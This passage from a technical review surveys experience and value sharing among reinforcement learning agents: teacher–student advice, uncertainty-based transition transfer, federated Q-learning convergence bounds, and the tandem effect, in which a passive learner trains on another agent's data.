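Torrey and Taylor's rule hurt performance when the teachers were also learners. Between episodes 100 and 750, the agents scored significantly less often than with no advice, and afterwards they did no better. Da Silva and colleagues then let students report their intended action, so that teachers gave advice only when that action looked like a mistake. The advice budget lasted longer, but the agents ended up performing worse because they received more misleading advice. Adding one trained agent to the team didn't prevent the early harm, since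 the other two still gave bad advice.

Tan's episode sharing did better but ran out of budget after 80 episodes, because each transition used one unit. It sped up learning for a while and then made no difference.

### Transitions from a temporary teacher

Castagna and Dusparic objected that advice from an imperfect peer overrides the student's policy and can delay the student's learning. In their algorithm, Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning, agents also choose a temporary teacher, but the teacher supplies transitions instead of advice, so the receivers keep choosing their own actions.

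The method needs a measure of how familiar an agent is with a transition. In place of visit counts, Castagna and Dusparic adapted random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first keeps its random starting weights. The second trains to reproduce the first one's outputs on whatever the agent encounters. The uncertainty about an input $x$ is the mean squared difference between their $m$ outputs:

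$$u(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(\hat f_k(x) - f_k(x)\big)^2$$

The second network matches the first well only on inputs like those it has trained on, so a large difference between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar input, even though the outputs themselves have no meaning.

In the original technique, $x$ is only the state. Castagna and Dusparic use the whole transition, $(s,a,r,s')$. For example, a hunting agent may have faced its prey many times and always turned away. A state-based measure would give a low uncertainty there, even though the agent has never tried to catch the prey. In a small test, they kept an agent in one state and had it repeat an action for 250 steps, switch to another for 25, and then return to the first. The state-based uncertainty didn't respond to either switch. The transition-based uncertainty jumped at the first switch and rose less at the second. Castagna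 has suggested testing whether the state and action alone would be enough.

The algorithm works like this:

1. Each agent acts and learns as usual. It labels every new transition with its current uncertainty and stores it in a transfer buffer.
2. Every few hundred episodes, the system selects one agent as the source.
3. Every other agent calculates its own uncertainty about the transitions in the source's buffer and picks a batch.
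4. Each receiver trains on its batch, and then all the agents go back to learning separately.

The source is either the agent with the lowest average uncertainty in its transfer buffer or the agent with the highest average return over recent episodes, depending on the selection rule.

For picking transitions, Castagna and Dusparic tested three filters. All use the confidence gap, which is the receiver's uncertainty minus the source's label:

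- Random above the median: the receiver draws at random from transitions whose gap is above the median.
- Highest gap: the receiver takes the transitions with the largest gaps.
- Gap plus surprise: the receiver rescales the gap and its own TD error to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and takes the highest totals.

The last filter uses the receiver's own TD error, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues had suggested. To pick a few hundred transitions, each receiver has to examine the source's whole buffer, which held up to 100,000 transitions in one task. Castagna and Dusparic say the method needs little communication, but they count only the transitions the receivers pick.

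### A transfer with invented numbers

Suppose the average uncertainty is 0.2 in A's buffer, 0.35 in B's and 0.5 in C's. Under the first rule, A becomes the source. Its buffer holds four transitions, and B may pick one.

| Transition | A's label | B's uncertainty | Gap | B's TD error | Gap plus surprise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.47 |
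| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.33 |

The median gap is 0.4, so the random filter picks transition 1 or 2. The highest-gap filter picks transition 1. The combined filter picks transition 2, whose total is

$$\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.7-0.1} + \frac{1.0-0.2}{1.2-0.2} \approx 1.47$$

C chooses its own transitions from the same buffer. If its uncertainty about transition 1 is only 0.1, the gap is zero and C will choose other transitions.

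Suppose transition 4 is the first time A caught any prey. A labels a transition when it happens, before its second network has trained on it, so a new discovery gets a high label. B is uncertain about it too, so the gap is small and the highest-gap filter ranks it third. This filter therefore favours experience already familiar to the source. SUPER instead sends a discovery while it is still surprising to the source.

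### Results in three tasks

Castagna and Dusparic trained five agents on separate copies of Cart-Pole for 1,800 episodes. They tested all 18 combinations of two source rules, three filters and three batch sizes, running each 20 times. Transfer improved performance at some points in training and reduced it at others. The benefits were mild and began around episode 1,400, and no combination was best throughout.

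The second task, Multi-Team Predator-Prey, had two teams of four predators on a 12-by-12 grid. Each team had to catch its own two prey, and a predator lost a point for catching the other team's. Only one team shared experience. All 18 settings again gave similar results, although the highest-gap filter usually did best and the random filter worst. Increasing the batch size beyond 500 brought no general improvement.

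The best of the 18 settings gave higher rewards, more catches and more wins than no transfer. But Castagna and Dusparic picked it after seeing the results, which probably makes its advantage look somewhat larger than it is.

The clearest gain came in Half Field Offense, where three learners attacked a defender and a goalkeeper for 20,000 episodes. Castagna and Dusparic used a single setting for this task, with the average-uncertainty rule, the highest-gap filter and batches of only 100 transitions. Over the last 5,000 episodes, agents that shared experience were on average twice as likely to score as those that didn't.

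The effect is large for so little data. There were at most 45 transfers, so each agent borrowed no more than 4,500 transitions, fewer than one for every four episodes it played. Castagna and Dusparic didn't test random batches in this task, or extra training on an agent's own transitions, so it isn't clear how much the choice of source and transitions contributed. They also ran each method only ten times, and when goals are rare, a few lucky runs can make a noticeable difference.

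### Advice from trained experts

Castagna and Dusparic also compared their method with advice from agents that had finished training. A student asked for help when its uncertainty passed a threshold. In Cart-Pole and Predator-Prey, three trained agents voted on the student's action.

In all three tasks the students started well and then levelled off. In Cart-Pole, they did very well for the first 100 episodes, slipped back until about episode 600 and then improved little. In Predator-Prey, they earned positive rewards in the first 200 episodes, when all the other agents were losing points heavily. By the end they won about as often as the agents that shared transitions, but they attempted too many catches and lost half a point for each failed attempt.

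In Half Field Offense, teams with expert advice scored in about half of their test episodes from episode 7,000 onwards. The agents that shared transitions had closed most of the gap by episode 20,000. They had not caught up when the runs ended, but Castagna thinks they might have eventually.

Castagna attributes the plateau to advice limiting a student to its teacher's level. The way students asked for advice may also be responsible. In Cart-Pole, the uncertainty measure was the disagreement among five parts of the student's network. With only two actions, it could take just three values, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, so no threshold could distinguish finely between states. Castagna blames the threshold for much of the weak performance in Cart-Pole and Predator-Prey, so these results don't establish that students given expert advice must plateau.

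The comparison also leaves out the experts' training time, which Taylor and colleagues objected to in sequential transfer. Castagna still recommends expert advice in complex tasks if a very good expert is available.

Advice from other learners did about as well as shared transitions in Cart-Pole and Predator-Prey. But the advice method required learners to compare their uncertainties at every step. Castagna and Dusparic didn't test it in Half Field Offense because these comparisons could have required 30 million messages.

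### Batch size, timing and different agents

The best batch size depended on the task. In Cart-Pole, batches of 5,000 generally worked better than smaller ones, except with the random filter. In Predator-Prey, batches of that size tended to lower performance. Castagna suggests that the predators spent much of their time looking at empty cells, so a large batch contained many transitions with nothing to learn from. Similarly, in Castagna's offline study on a simpler version of the game, pre-training on 5,000 transitions helped new agents, but 10,000 helped less and sometimes hurt.

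Neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis tests how often agents should share. Castagna proposes comparing frequent small transfers with rare large ones. This comparison would isolate the effect of timing only if both groups of agents received the same total number of transitions. In Predator-Prey, for example, one group could receive 500 transitions every 300 episodes and the other 50 every 30.

The method assumes that all agents have the same task, but the thesis also tests it on agents with different experience. In a simulation of shared taxis in Manhattan, four learners each controlled the vehicles in one zone. Sharing transitions slightly reduced the number of requests the fleet served. Expert advice hurt performance most, although the differences between methods were moderate. Each taxi's observation includes its position, so a network can distinguish the zones, but most borrowed transitions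 describe places the receiver never handles.

In another version, all four learners covered the same area, but two trained on morning demand and two on evening demand. The morning data therefore came from streets that the evening learners also used. When Castagna tested the evening learners on evening requests, those that had shared experience served more requests than those that hadn't, without driving further in total.

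### When the most confident learner is wrong

An agent can have low uncertainty in these methods without being skilled, because random network distillation gives a low value to anything the agent has repeated often enough, whether or not it led to a reward. A predator that circles in an empty corner for thousands of steps will have a very low average uncertainty, and may be chosen as the source over one that has just begun to catch prey. Castagna acknowledges that the average-uncertainty rule is prone to this in Predator-Prey. In the taxi simulation with morning and evening learners, one agent was the source most of the time, and Castagna concluded that the uncertainty measure was unsuitable for choosing a source there.

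Visit counts have the same weakness, and da Silva and colleagues call them a very coarse measure of how good a policy is. Their formula for giving advice can worsen this because it also uses the gap between Q-values. Suppose a peer has visited a state 25 times, and two actions there each have a true value of 0.5. If the peer's estimates are correct, the gap is zero and the peer never gives advice. If the peer wrongly values one action at 0.9, the gap is 0.4 and the peer gives advice 84% of the time.

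The harm done by a confident but wrong teacher depends on what it shares. If it gives advice, the student takes a bad action, whereas if it shares transitions, it mostly fills the batch with useless records, at least if the agents' circumstances are alike. This is a reason to share transitions when nobody knows which learner is best.

Recent returns are an imperfect basis for selecting the source because they depend on luck and on an agent's partners as well as its skill. In Half Field Offense, every attacker receives the same reward for a goal, so their returns can't be used to tell which of them plays best. In Predator-Prey, where individual rewards differ, the average-uncertainty rule did slightly better than the rule based on returns. In Cart-Pole, the choice of rule made little difference.

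A student can also learn which teachers to trust. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that combine several advisers. They report that their agents learned to ignore bad advice and outperformed the baselines in three test environments.

### Advice from agents with a similar view

Zu, Lv and colleagues argue in *CCKS* (June 2026) that even an experienced teacher's advice may be useless to a student in a very different situation. Their method gives more weight to teachers whose view of the situation is similar to the student's. It relies on a consensus model, a small network that turns each agent's partial view into a list of numbers. The network trains by contrastive learning, which teaches it to produce similar outputs for inputs that belong together. Here, those inputs are agents'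 different views of the same overall situation, which should all give nearly the same output, $c$.

A student broadcasts its observation along with $c$ and a summary of its Q-values. A peer answers only if it has met that observation before, is at least as certain as the student about what to do, and has a value estimate within the student's own range. Certainty here means low entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent's preferences are spread across the actions. The student then weights each teacher $t$ by

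$$\mu_t = \frac{e^{E_t}}{\sum_k e^{E_k}}, \qquad E_t = -\lVert c_{\text{student}} - c_t \rVert \, H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the teacher's entropy. The student uses these weights to average the teachers' action probabilities, which gives every action a score.

The student doesn't have to follow the advice. It samples an action from its own policy, and if that action is among the $K$ lowest-scoring, it samples once more. It also adds a fraction of the chosen action's score to its reward, so the teachers influence its learning as well as its choice of actions.

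Zu and colleagues added this method to independent Q-learning and ran it with five random seeds on several StarCraft battles and simulated football scenarios. The combination learned faster and performed better overall than independent Q-learning alone and three other methods, including da Silva's advice scheme. In football, its agents scored more and finished episodes sooner. Zu and colleagues show these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They think da Silva's agents did worse in StarCraft because those agents imitated their teachers too much.

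Advice may not account for all of the improvement, because each agent also feeds $c$ into its own policy as an extra input. On one StarCraft map, Zu and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time. Without knowledge sharing, the win rate was less consistent and, by their description, slightly lower. An intermediate $K$ worked best. Small values slowed learning in football, while very large ones sped it up at first but led to worse final results, probably because the agents explored too little.

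The conditions for answering can exclude useful teachers. If a student has never found a reward and values every action close to zero, a peer that has correctly learned that the state is worth 1 falls outside the student's range and does not answer.

The weights don't fully protect against a confident but wrong teacher either, because the formula multiplies the difference in view by the entropy. Suppose one teacher has a difference of 0.1 and an entropy of 1, while another has a difference of 2 but is almost certain what to do, with an entropy of 0.01. Their values of $E_t$ are −0.1 and −0.02, so the second teacher gets 52% of the weight. A teacher with zero entropy would get the highest possible score however different its view. Adding the two terms instead would stop certainty from cancelling out a difference in view.

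## Averaging value estimates when agents visit different states

Agents can also merge all their value estimates without teachers, as Tan's hunters did when they averaged their tables. In federated Q-learning, a central server does the averaging and the agents don't share their transitions, often for privacy. If the agents visit different states, each table contains some entries based on ample experience and others that have barely changed from their initial values. The server then has to decide how much weight to give each agent's entry.

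### The algorithm

Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, compared two ways of weighting the entries. Their $K$ agents start with identical tables and repeat these steps:

1. Each agent acts for $\tau$ steps, using the ordinary Q-learning update on each pair of state and action it visits.
2. Each agent sends its table to the server.
3. The server computes a weighted average for every pair, $Q(s,a) = \sum_k \alpha^k(s,a)\,Q^k(s,a)$.
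4. All the agents replace their tables with the result.

Equal averaging sets every weight to $1/K$. Importance averaging uses

$$\alpha^k(s,a) = \frac{(1-\eta)^{-N^k(s,a)}}{\sum_j (1-\eta)^{-N^j(s,a)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N^k(s,a)$ counts agent $k$'s visits to the pair since the last averaging. Each visit shrinks the old error by a factor of $1-\eta$, so an agent's weight grows as its remaining error shrinks. The agents have to send their visit counts too, which doubles the communication.

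The analysis assumes that every state-action pair has its own table entry and that each agent acts in its own copy of the same environment. Each agent also follows a fixed behaviour policy. It never uses its improving table to choose actions, so sharing can't change the data it collects later.

### Why visits should count

Suppose an action is worth 0.8. One agent estimates 0.8 after 99 visits, and another still estimates 0 after one visit. Averaging the two estimates equally gives 0.40, while weighting them in proportion to visits gives $0.99 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0 \approx 0.79$. The exponential weights of Woo and colleagues also give 0.79 with a learning rate of 0.05, but only 0.58 with a rate of 0.01.

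With equal averaging, the experienced agent starts the next round from 0.40. The problem grows with the number of agents. If only one of $K$ agents ever visits a pair, the others return the old value each round, so averaging can remove at most $1/K$ of that value's error per round, however much the one agent learns.

It still helps here that agents visit different states. In Example 1, records from other states did harm because the estimator couldn't tell the states apart. A table stores each state separately, and because the environment is the same for every agent, each entry has one correct value. An agent that visits other states doesn't change that value, and it can fill in entries that the others lack.

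### The bounds

Let $\mu^k(s,a)$ be the fraction of its time that agent $k$ spends on a pair. Three quantities matter:

- $\mu_{\min}$ is the lowest such fraction for any agent and any pair. It is zero if even one agent misses a pair.
- $\mu_{\text{avg}}$ is the lowest fraction for any pair after averaging across agents. It is above zero as long as somebody visits every pair.
- $C_{\text{het}}$ is the largest ratio of one agent's fraction to the average for that pair. It is 1 if all the agents visit pairs equally often, and at most $K$.

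The table shows how many steps each agent needs for every entry to be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a start-up term. $S$ is the number of states.

| Method | Who must visit every pair | Steps per agent |
|---|---|---:|
| One agent alone | That agent | $\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Equal averaging, 2022 analysis | Every agent | $\frac{S^2}{K\mu_{\min}^5(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^2}$ |
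| Equal averaging, 2023 analysis | The agents together | $\frac{C_{\text{het}}}{K\mu_{\text{avg}}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Importance averaging | The agents together | $\frac{1}{K\mu_{\text{avg}}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$ |

The $K$ in the denominator gives a linear speedup, so twice as many agents need half as many steps each. Khodadadian and colleagues proved a linear speedup in 2022, but only if every agent visits every state-action pair. Woo and colleagues showed that the agents only need to cover these pairs jointly, for either kind of averaging. With equal averaging, however, the bound includes the factor $C_{\text{het}}$, which can cancel the whole speedup. The federated bounds also contain an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ about ten agents are needed to improve on the bound for one agent with the same coverage.

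### Twenty agents with one action each

To test this, Woo and colleagues built an environment with two states and 20 actions and had each of 20 agents always take a different action. Each agent visited only two of the 40 state-action pairs, so none could learn the full table alone. Here $C_{\text{het}}$ is 20. Both methods reached the correct values, but importance averaging was much faster.

The error formulas in the proofs help explain the gap. When agents average every 50 steps, each agent visits each of its two pairs about 25 times per round. At the experiment's learning rates, each round removes about 5% of the old error under equal averaging and 11.5% under importance averaging. When the agents averaged after every step, the two methods performed almost equally well. Equal averaging got worse as the interval grew. Importance averaging improved up to 50 steps, then got worse because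 its estimates became noisier.

The theorem for importance averaging doesn't cover this experiment, because it limits $\tau$ to $(1-\gamma)/(16\eta)$ or $1/(4K\eta)$, whichever is smaller. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the server must average so often that no agent's weight can exceed another's by more than about 0.6%. Importance averaging is then almost the same as equal averaging, so at least part of the gap between the two bounds probably comes from the proofs. The evidence that the weights help comes from the experiment, where $\tau$ was 400 times larger than the theorem allows.

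Averaging more often also requires more communication. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that agents that communicate at intervals can't get any speedup unless the amount they communicate is at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. This minimum rises about tenfold when $\gamma$ goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

### When an agent sends false values

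Joint coverage has a weakness if some agents are faulty or malicious. If only one agent visits a pair, the server has nothing to check its estimate against. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, let a fraction $\epsilon$ of $N$ agents, always less than half, send anything they like. In their algorithm, each agent gathers a batch of data before reporting, and the server discards extreme reports before averaging. If every honest agent visits every pair, the error after $T$ steps per agent is at most of order

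$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min} N T}} + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min} T}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ plays the role of $\mu_{\min}$. With 100 agents, ten of them corrupt, the two terms are equal. Adding more agents in the same proportions shrinks only the first term, although more data per agent shrinks both. Maity and Mitra also proved that no algorithm can avoid a cost of the second kind. They extended the method to agents that cover different parts of the space, but each pair then needs enough redundancy among the agents that know about it. Covering everything exactly once is no longer enough.

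### When the environments differ

All these results assume that each entry has one correct value. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its agents have the same states, actions and rewards, but the same action can lead to different states in different environments.

Suppose going left leads one agent to a goal worth 1 and another to a dead end worth 0, while going right does the opposite. Waiting is worth 0.6 to both. If the agents average their estimates equally, left and right are each valued at 0.5, so both agents wait and get 0.6, although each could have earned 1 by learning alone. More visits don't help, and neither does weighting the average by visits, which only pulls the shared value towards the environment of whichever agent tried the action most.

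Jin and colleagues proved that equal averaging converges to the best values for an imaginary environment, whose transition probabilities are the average of the real ones. They also proved that no single policy need be best for every starting state. For any policy, the gap between its value in the imaginary environment and its average value in the real ones is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\kappa_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

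where $\kappa_1$ measures how much the transitions differ. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound says nothing once $\kappa_1$ passes about 0.11.

A two-state example shows how misleading the imaginary environment can be. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, state 2 gives no reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One agent always stays in its current state, and the other switches states at every step.

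| | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent that stays | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Agent that switches | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Average of the two | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Imaginary environment | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Jin and colleagues state as a lemma that the imaginary value is never higher than the real average. State 2 is a counterexample, so the lemma can't hold in general.

### Slower convergence between averages

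The agents in that analysis know their transition probabilities, but Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, studied agents that have to learn from samples. If the agents average after every update, they keep the linear speedup. If they make $E$ updates between averages, each table drifts towards the values for its own environment, and they keep the speedup only while $K(E-1)$ is below a threshold. The threshold is lower when the environments differ more and higher when the required accuracy is stricter. Above it, adding agents no longer reduces the number of samples each one needs. Using the staying and switching agents from the example above, Wang and colleagues proved that with a constant learning rate the error sometimes can't shrink faster than order $E/((1-\gamma)T)$, so a better proof wouldn't remove the slowdown.

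They also trained 20 agents in 20 different random mazes. With constant learning rates of 0.05 or more, the error fell quickly, then rose again and levelled off. This rebound didn't occur when the mazes were identical. A much smaller rate avoided the rebound, but after 20,000 updates the error had fallen only from about 100 to about 24. Starting at 0.05 and switching to the small rate at the right moment reduced the error to 2.75, but how to find that moment in advance is still unsolved.

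All these errors measure distance from the imaginary environment's values, not how well the agents act. In one of Jin's tasks, a windy cliff walk, agents that averaged regularly reached a return of 129.55, while agents that trained separately and averaged only once at the end reached 129.12. The tables can therefore be far from the theoretical target and still lead to nearly the same decisions.

Jin's group also averaged neural networks for agents balancing poles of different lengths. These agents learned faster in their own environments than agents that didn't communicate. Performance improved further when each agent kept a small private part of the network to describe its own environment. This private part is much like the variant labels that a shared value estimator uses to distinguish tasks.

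### Sharing weights instead of table entries

Tables are impractical when there are very many states. A common alternative is to describe each state-action pair by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. Experience of one pair then changes the estimates for others, so the guarantees for tables don't automatically apply.

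Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a speedup for this case if the features describe the environment exactly. Their agents send summary statistics to the server instead of averaging finished estimates. Unlike the agents of Woo and colleagues, they also use what they have learned to guide exploration. For $M$ agents, $T$ episodes each and $H$ steps per episode, total regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally from the start) is at most of order $\sqrt{Md^3H^4T}$. The bound per agent is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so with 100 agents it is one tenth of the bound for a single agent.

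This guarantee holds only when the environments differ by at most about $\sqrt{d/(MT)}$. With ten features, 100 agents and 10,000 episodes, that limit is about 0.003, and adding agents or episodes lowers it further. All the agents also follow the same policy, so judged by the number of policies, this is closer to distributed training than to transfer between learners.

Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, allowed both transitions and rewards to differ. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that uses the next action the agent actually takes, not the best one available. The agents update their weights $\theta$ separately, the server averages them, and everyone adopts the resulting policy. The shared weights converge to the solution of

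$$\sum_{c=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_c\big[\phi(s,a)\,\delta_c(\theta)\big] = 0$$

where $\delta_c$ is agent $c$'s TD error and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over the pairs that agent visits under the shared policy. An environment in which a state comes up often therefore has more influence on the estimate there. For this reason, the solution generally differs from the one for the imaginary environment.

The linear speedup also holds here, up to smaller error terms that don't shrink with the number of agents. The proof requires the policy to change only gradually as the estimates change. Long gaps between averages add a bias, but in tests with two small random environments it became large only at 10,000 updates per round. The shared weights can also differ from an agent's own best weights by an amount that grows with the differences in transitions and rewards, and averaging more often doesn't eliminate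 this error. None of these theorems guarantees that an agent will do better in its own environment than if it had learned alone.

Averaging values may also be the wrong choice when environments differ a lot. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that methods that directly adjust a shared policy outperformed federated Q-learning on two such problems, though these were small tasks with only four runs each.

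Mangold and colleagues also tried their method with neural networks on identical copies of Cart-Pole, a setting their theorems don't cover. The agents learned faster and more steadily than a single agent if they averaged often enough. When they made too many updates between averaging steps, their rewards dropped just after each averaging step.

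## Two learners fed the same data by one of them

In most of the methods described so far, learners gather at least some of their own experience. A stricter test is to train two learners on the same data but let only one choose the actions. The learner that doesn't act usually does much worse, which suggests that experience is more useful to the learner that collected it.

### One buffer, two robots

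Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, ran an early version of this test on simulated robots, including Hopper, a single leg that learns to hop. They trained two agents at once, each with a critic that estimated Q-values and an actor that learned to output the action with the highest estimate. Only one agent acted, and both trained for a million steps on the transitions it stored in a replay buffer.

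The passive agent did much worse in every run. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to what they call extrapolation error, in which the network has to extrapolate values for actions missing from the buffer, and those values then enter its training targets.

Training on the complete buffer of a much noisier agent gave the learner more varied data, but its values were still unstable. Expert data didn't help either, because the learner soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took. The same algorithm did learn well from 5,000 random steps in two toy tasks, which were small enough for random actions to cover.

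### Same batches, same order

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) made the comparison stricter in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training an active agent and a passive twin on the same batch at every update. Both used Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network picks the best next action and a slightly older copy of the network estimates that action's value. The two agents' networks had the same design but different random starting weights. The twin played only in test episodes, which weren't used to train it.

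The active agent took 200 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. The twin generally did much worse. The same happened in classic control tasks such as Cart-Pole, in simplified Atari-style games, and with a different agent whose network had memory. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers.

After 100 million steps, the highest-rated actions of the two agents differed in more than 75% of states on average. Two agents choosing at random among four actions would differ 75% of the time. There is no figure for two agents that each trained on their own data, and such agents might also disagree often, especially where several actions are about equally good. The result shows that identical data can produce very different policies, but it doesn't measure how much the differences reduce reward.

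The two networks tended to agree on the values of the actions the active agent usually took. They agreed less about the other actions.

### Ruling out explanations

One suspect was the twin's use of its own estimates in its targets, known as bootstrapping, which can amplify small errors. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore gave the twin the active agent's targets:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q_A\big(s',\,\arg\max_b Q_A(s',b)\big)$$

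Here $Q_A$ is the active agent's network and $\bar Q_A$ is its older copy. Both agents now trained on the same transitions with the same targets. The twin no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but the performance gap shrank only a little, and the twin still learned well only in the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but isn't their main cause. Severe overestimation was also limited to about 12 of the 57 games.

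Extra updates made the twin worse, so too little training wasn't the cause either. Changing the optimiser improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same. A larger buffer for the twin mostly delayed its decline.

The twin's score came closer to the active agent's when the active agent explored more by choosing more actions at random. The gap could have narrowed only because random actions hurt the active agent's own play. But more exploration also helped in a variant where the active agent had stopped learning, so its skill no longer depended on how much it explored. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference.

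The most revealing test used distillation, in which one network trains to reproduce another's outputs. The twin learned to match the active agent's values for every action in a state, including those the active agent hadn't taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. Giving the twin identical targets for the actions taken had barely helped, so it mainly lacked information about the other actions. The active agent's network contained usable estimates for those actions, but the transitions didn't include them. This result supports sharing value estimates as well as transitions.

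How the twin's network generalised also mattered. When the twin used the active agent's first four layers and trained only its own fifth layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

### Why the errors last

Suppose going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.2, but a learner values right at 1.1. If it acts for itself, it will usually go right and discover the mistake. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls to 1.01 after one try and 0.93 after two, so it now prefers left.

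A passive twin's overestimates don't affect which data it gets, so a twin with the same wrong estimate relies on the active agent's actions to correct that estimate. If the active agent already prefers left and goes right on only one visit in twenty, the twin needs about 40 visits to receive the same two corrections.

If the estimates were stored in a table, this would only delay learning. In a neural network, updates for other states also change the estimate for going right and may push it back up between the rare corrections.

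Small errors can also build up. If the twin chooses badly in 1% of states, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. One mistake may take it to a state the active agent rarely visits, where the twin's estimates are even less reliable.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured errors of this kind in an agent that collected all its own data while learning to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5% of its transitions, returned the simulator to those states, and tried the actions that the current policy would choose. The value estimates were less accurate for these actions than for the recorded ones. In that sense, even an agent that learns alone has the problem, because its buffer contains data from older versions of its policy. Its problem is milder than the twin's because it keeps adding transitions from its current policy. Overestimation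 grew when the agent made more updates per new step, which fits the finding that extra updates harmed the twin.

### When the source stops learning

The active agent was still learning in these experiments, so the twin's data kept changing. To see what happens with fixed data, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied its weights to a twin, and then stopped the original from learning normally. If both agents had continued learning from the same batches, they would have made the same updates and stayed identical.

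| What the twin trained on | Twin's starting weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Changing stream from an agent that was still learning | Random | It usually learned much less than the active agent |
| New transitions from a frozen policy | Copied from the trained agent | Performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games |
| A frozen buffer of the agent's last million transitions | Copied from the trained agent | Performance collapsed more slowly |
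| An agent that trained for a million steps, returned to the copied weights and repeated this | Copied from the trained agent | The twin did better than with the frozen policy, but not clearly better than with the frozen buffer |

The frozen policy played well, supplied unlimited new data, and was the twin's own policy at the start, but its data contained few examples of actions it rated as inferior. Although the frozen buffer was limited to a million transitions, they came from many stages of training and probably included a wider range of actions.

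The collapse also occurred without Q-learning. In one test, the twin only learned to predict the returns the frozen agent received, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions became more accurate on the recorded data, but its play collapsed when it chose actions by their predicted returns. A twin that started this training with random weights never played better than chance.

Fixed data is therefore only part of the problem. In the original tandem experiment, the active agent kept learning and its data kept changing, but the changes followed its own mistakes and discoveries, not the twin's. The table can't show exactly how much changing data helps, because the twins also started with different weights. It does show that a learner that never acts on its own estimates can still fail when its source keeps learning or when it starts from a good policy.

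### Adding some of the learner's own data

Ostrovski and colleagues then let the twin act too. Each agent filled its own buffer, and the twin trained on a mixture of data from both buffers. The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the twin's training data was its own, and it disappeared at 50%.

When half of its data was borrowed, the twin did about as well as the active agent, which trained only on its own data, so the result doesn't show that the borrowed half was useful. The twin also had to play the game to fill its buffer, so the experiment doesn't show that borrowing saves experience. Ostrovski and colleagues describe it as a simple experiment and leave a full study to later work.

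If several learners contribute equally to a common buffer, each learner's own data makes up 50% of it with two learners, 20% with five and 10% with ten. The tandem result is consistent with the one in Pursuit, where agents that shared selectively, and so had a higher proportion of their own data, did much better than agents that shared everything. However, the fixed number of updates in Pursuit could also explain that difference. Several peers are also likely to try a wider range of actions than a single one, so a learner in a group may need less of its own data than the twin did.

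The tandem agents didn't affect each other's environment, and the twin never sent anything back, so the experiments don't cover changing partners or errors that circulate between learners. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes a system closer to mutual exchange, in which each language model sets how many of its own answers and how many borrowed ones it trains on.

### Agents that learn a model of the world

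*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on episodes simulated by that model. Across 31 tasks in robotics and simple games, the passive twins generally did worse than the active agents.

In a maze, the active agent's final route passed through places that appeared a median of 650 times in the buffer, compared with 37 for the twin's route. The twin's policy had learned to exploit errors in the world model, so it went where the model was unreliable. Giving the twin an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step nearly closed the performance gap in one hopping task but left a large one in a four-legged running task. An accurate model therefore isn't always enough for a policy that can't influence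 what data the model learns from.

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had access to an active agent's complete buffer from the start. Some of these learned faster than the active agent because they could use its best episodes immediately. However, agents trained only on the second half of the buffer, which held most of the successful episodes, performed worse than agents trained on all of it. An agent that shares only its best experience may leave out what another agent needs to recover from mistakes.

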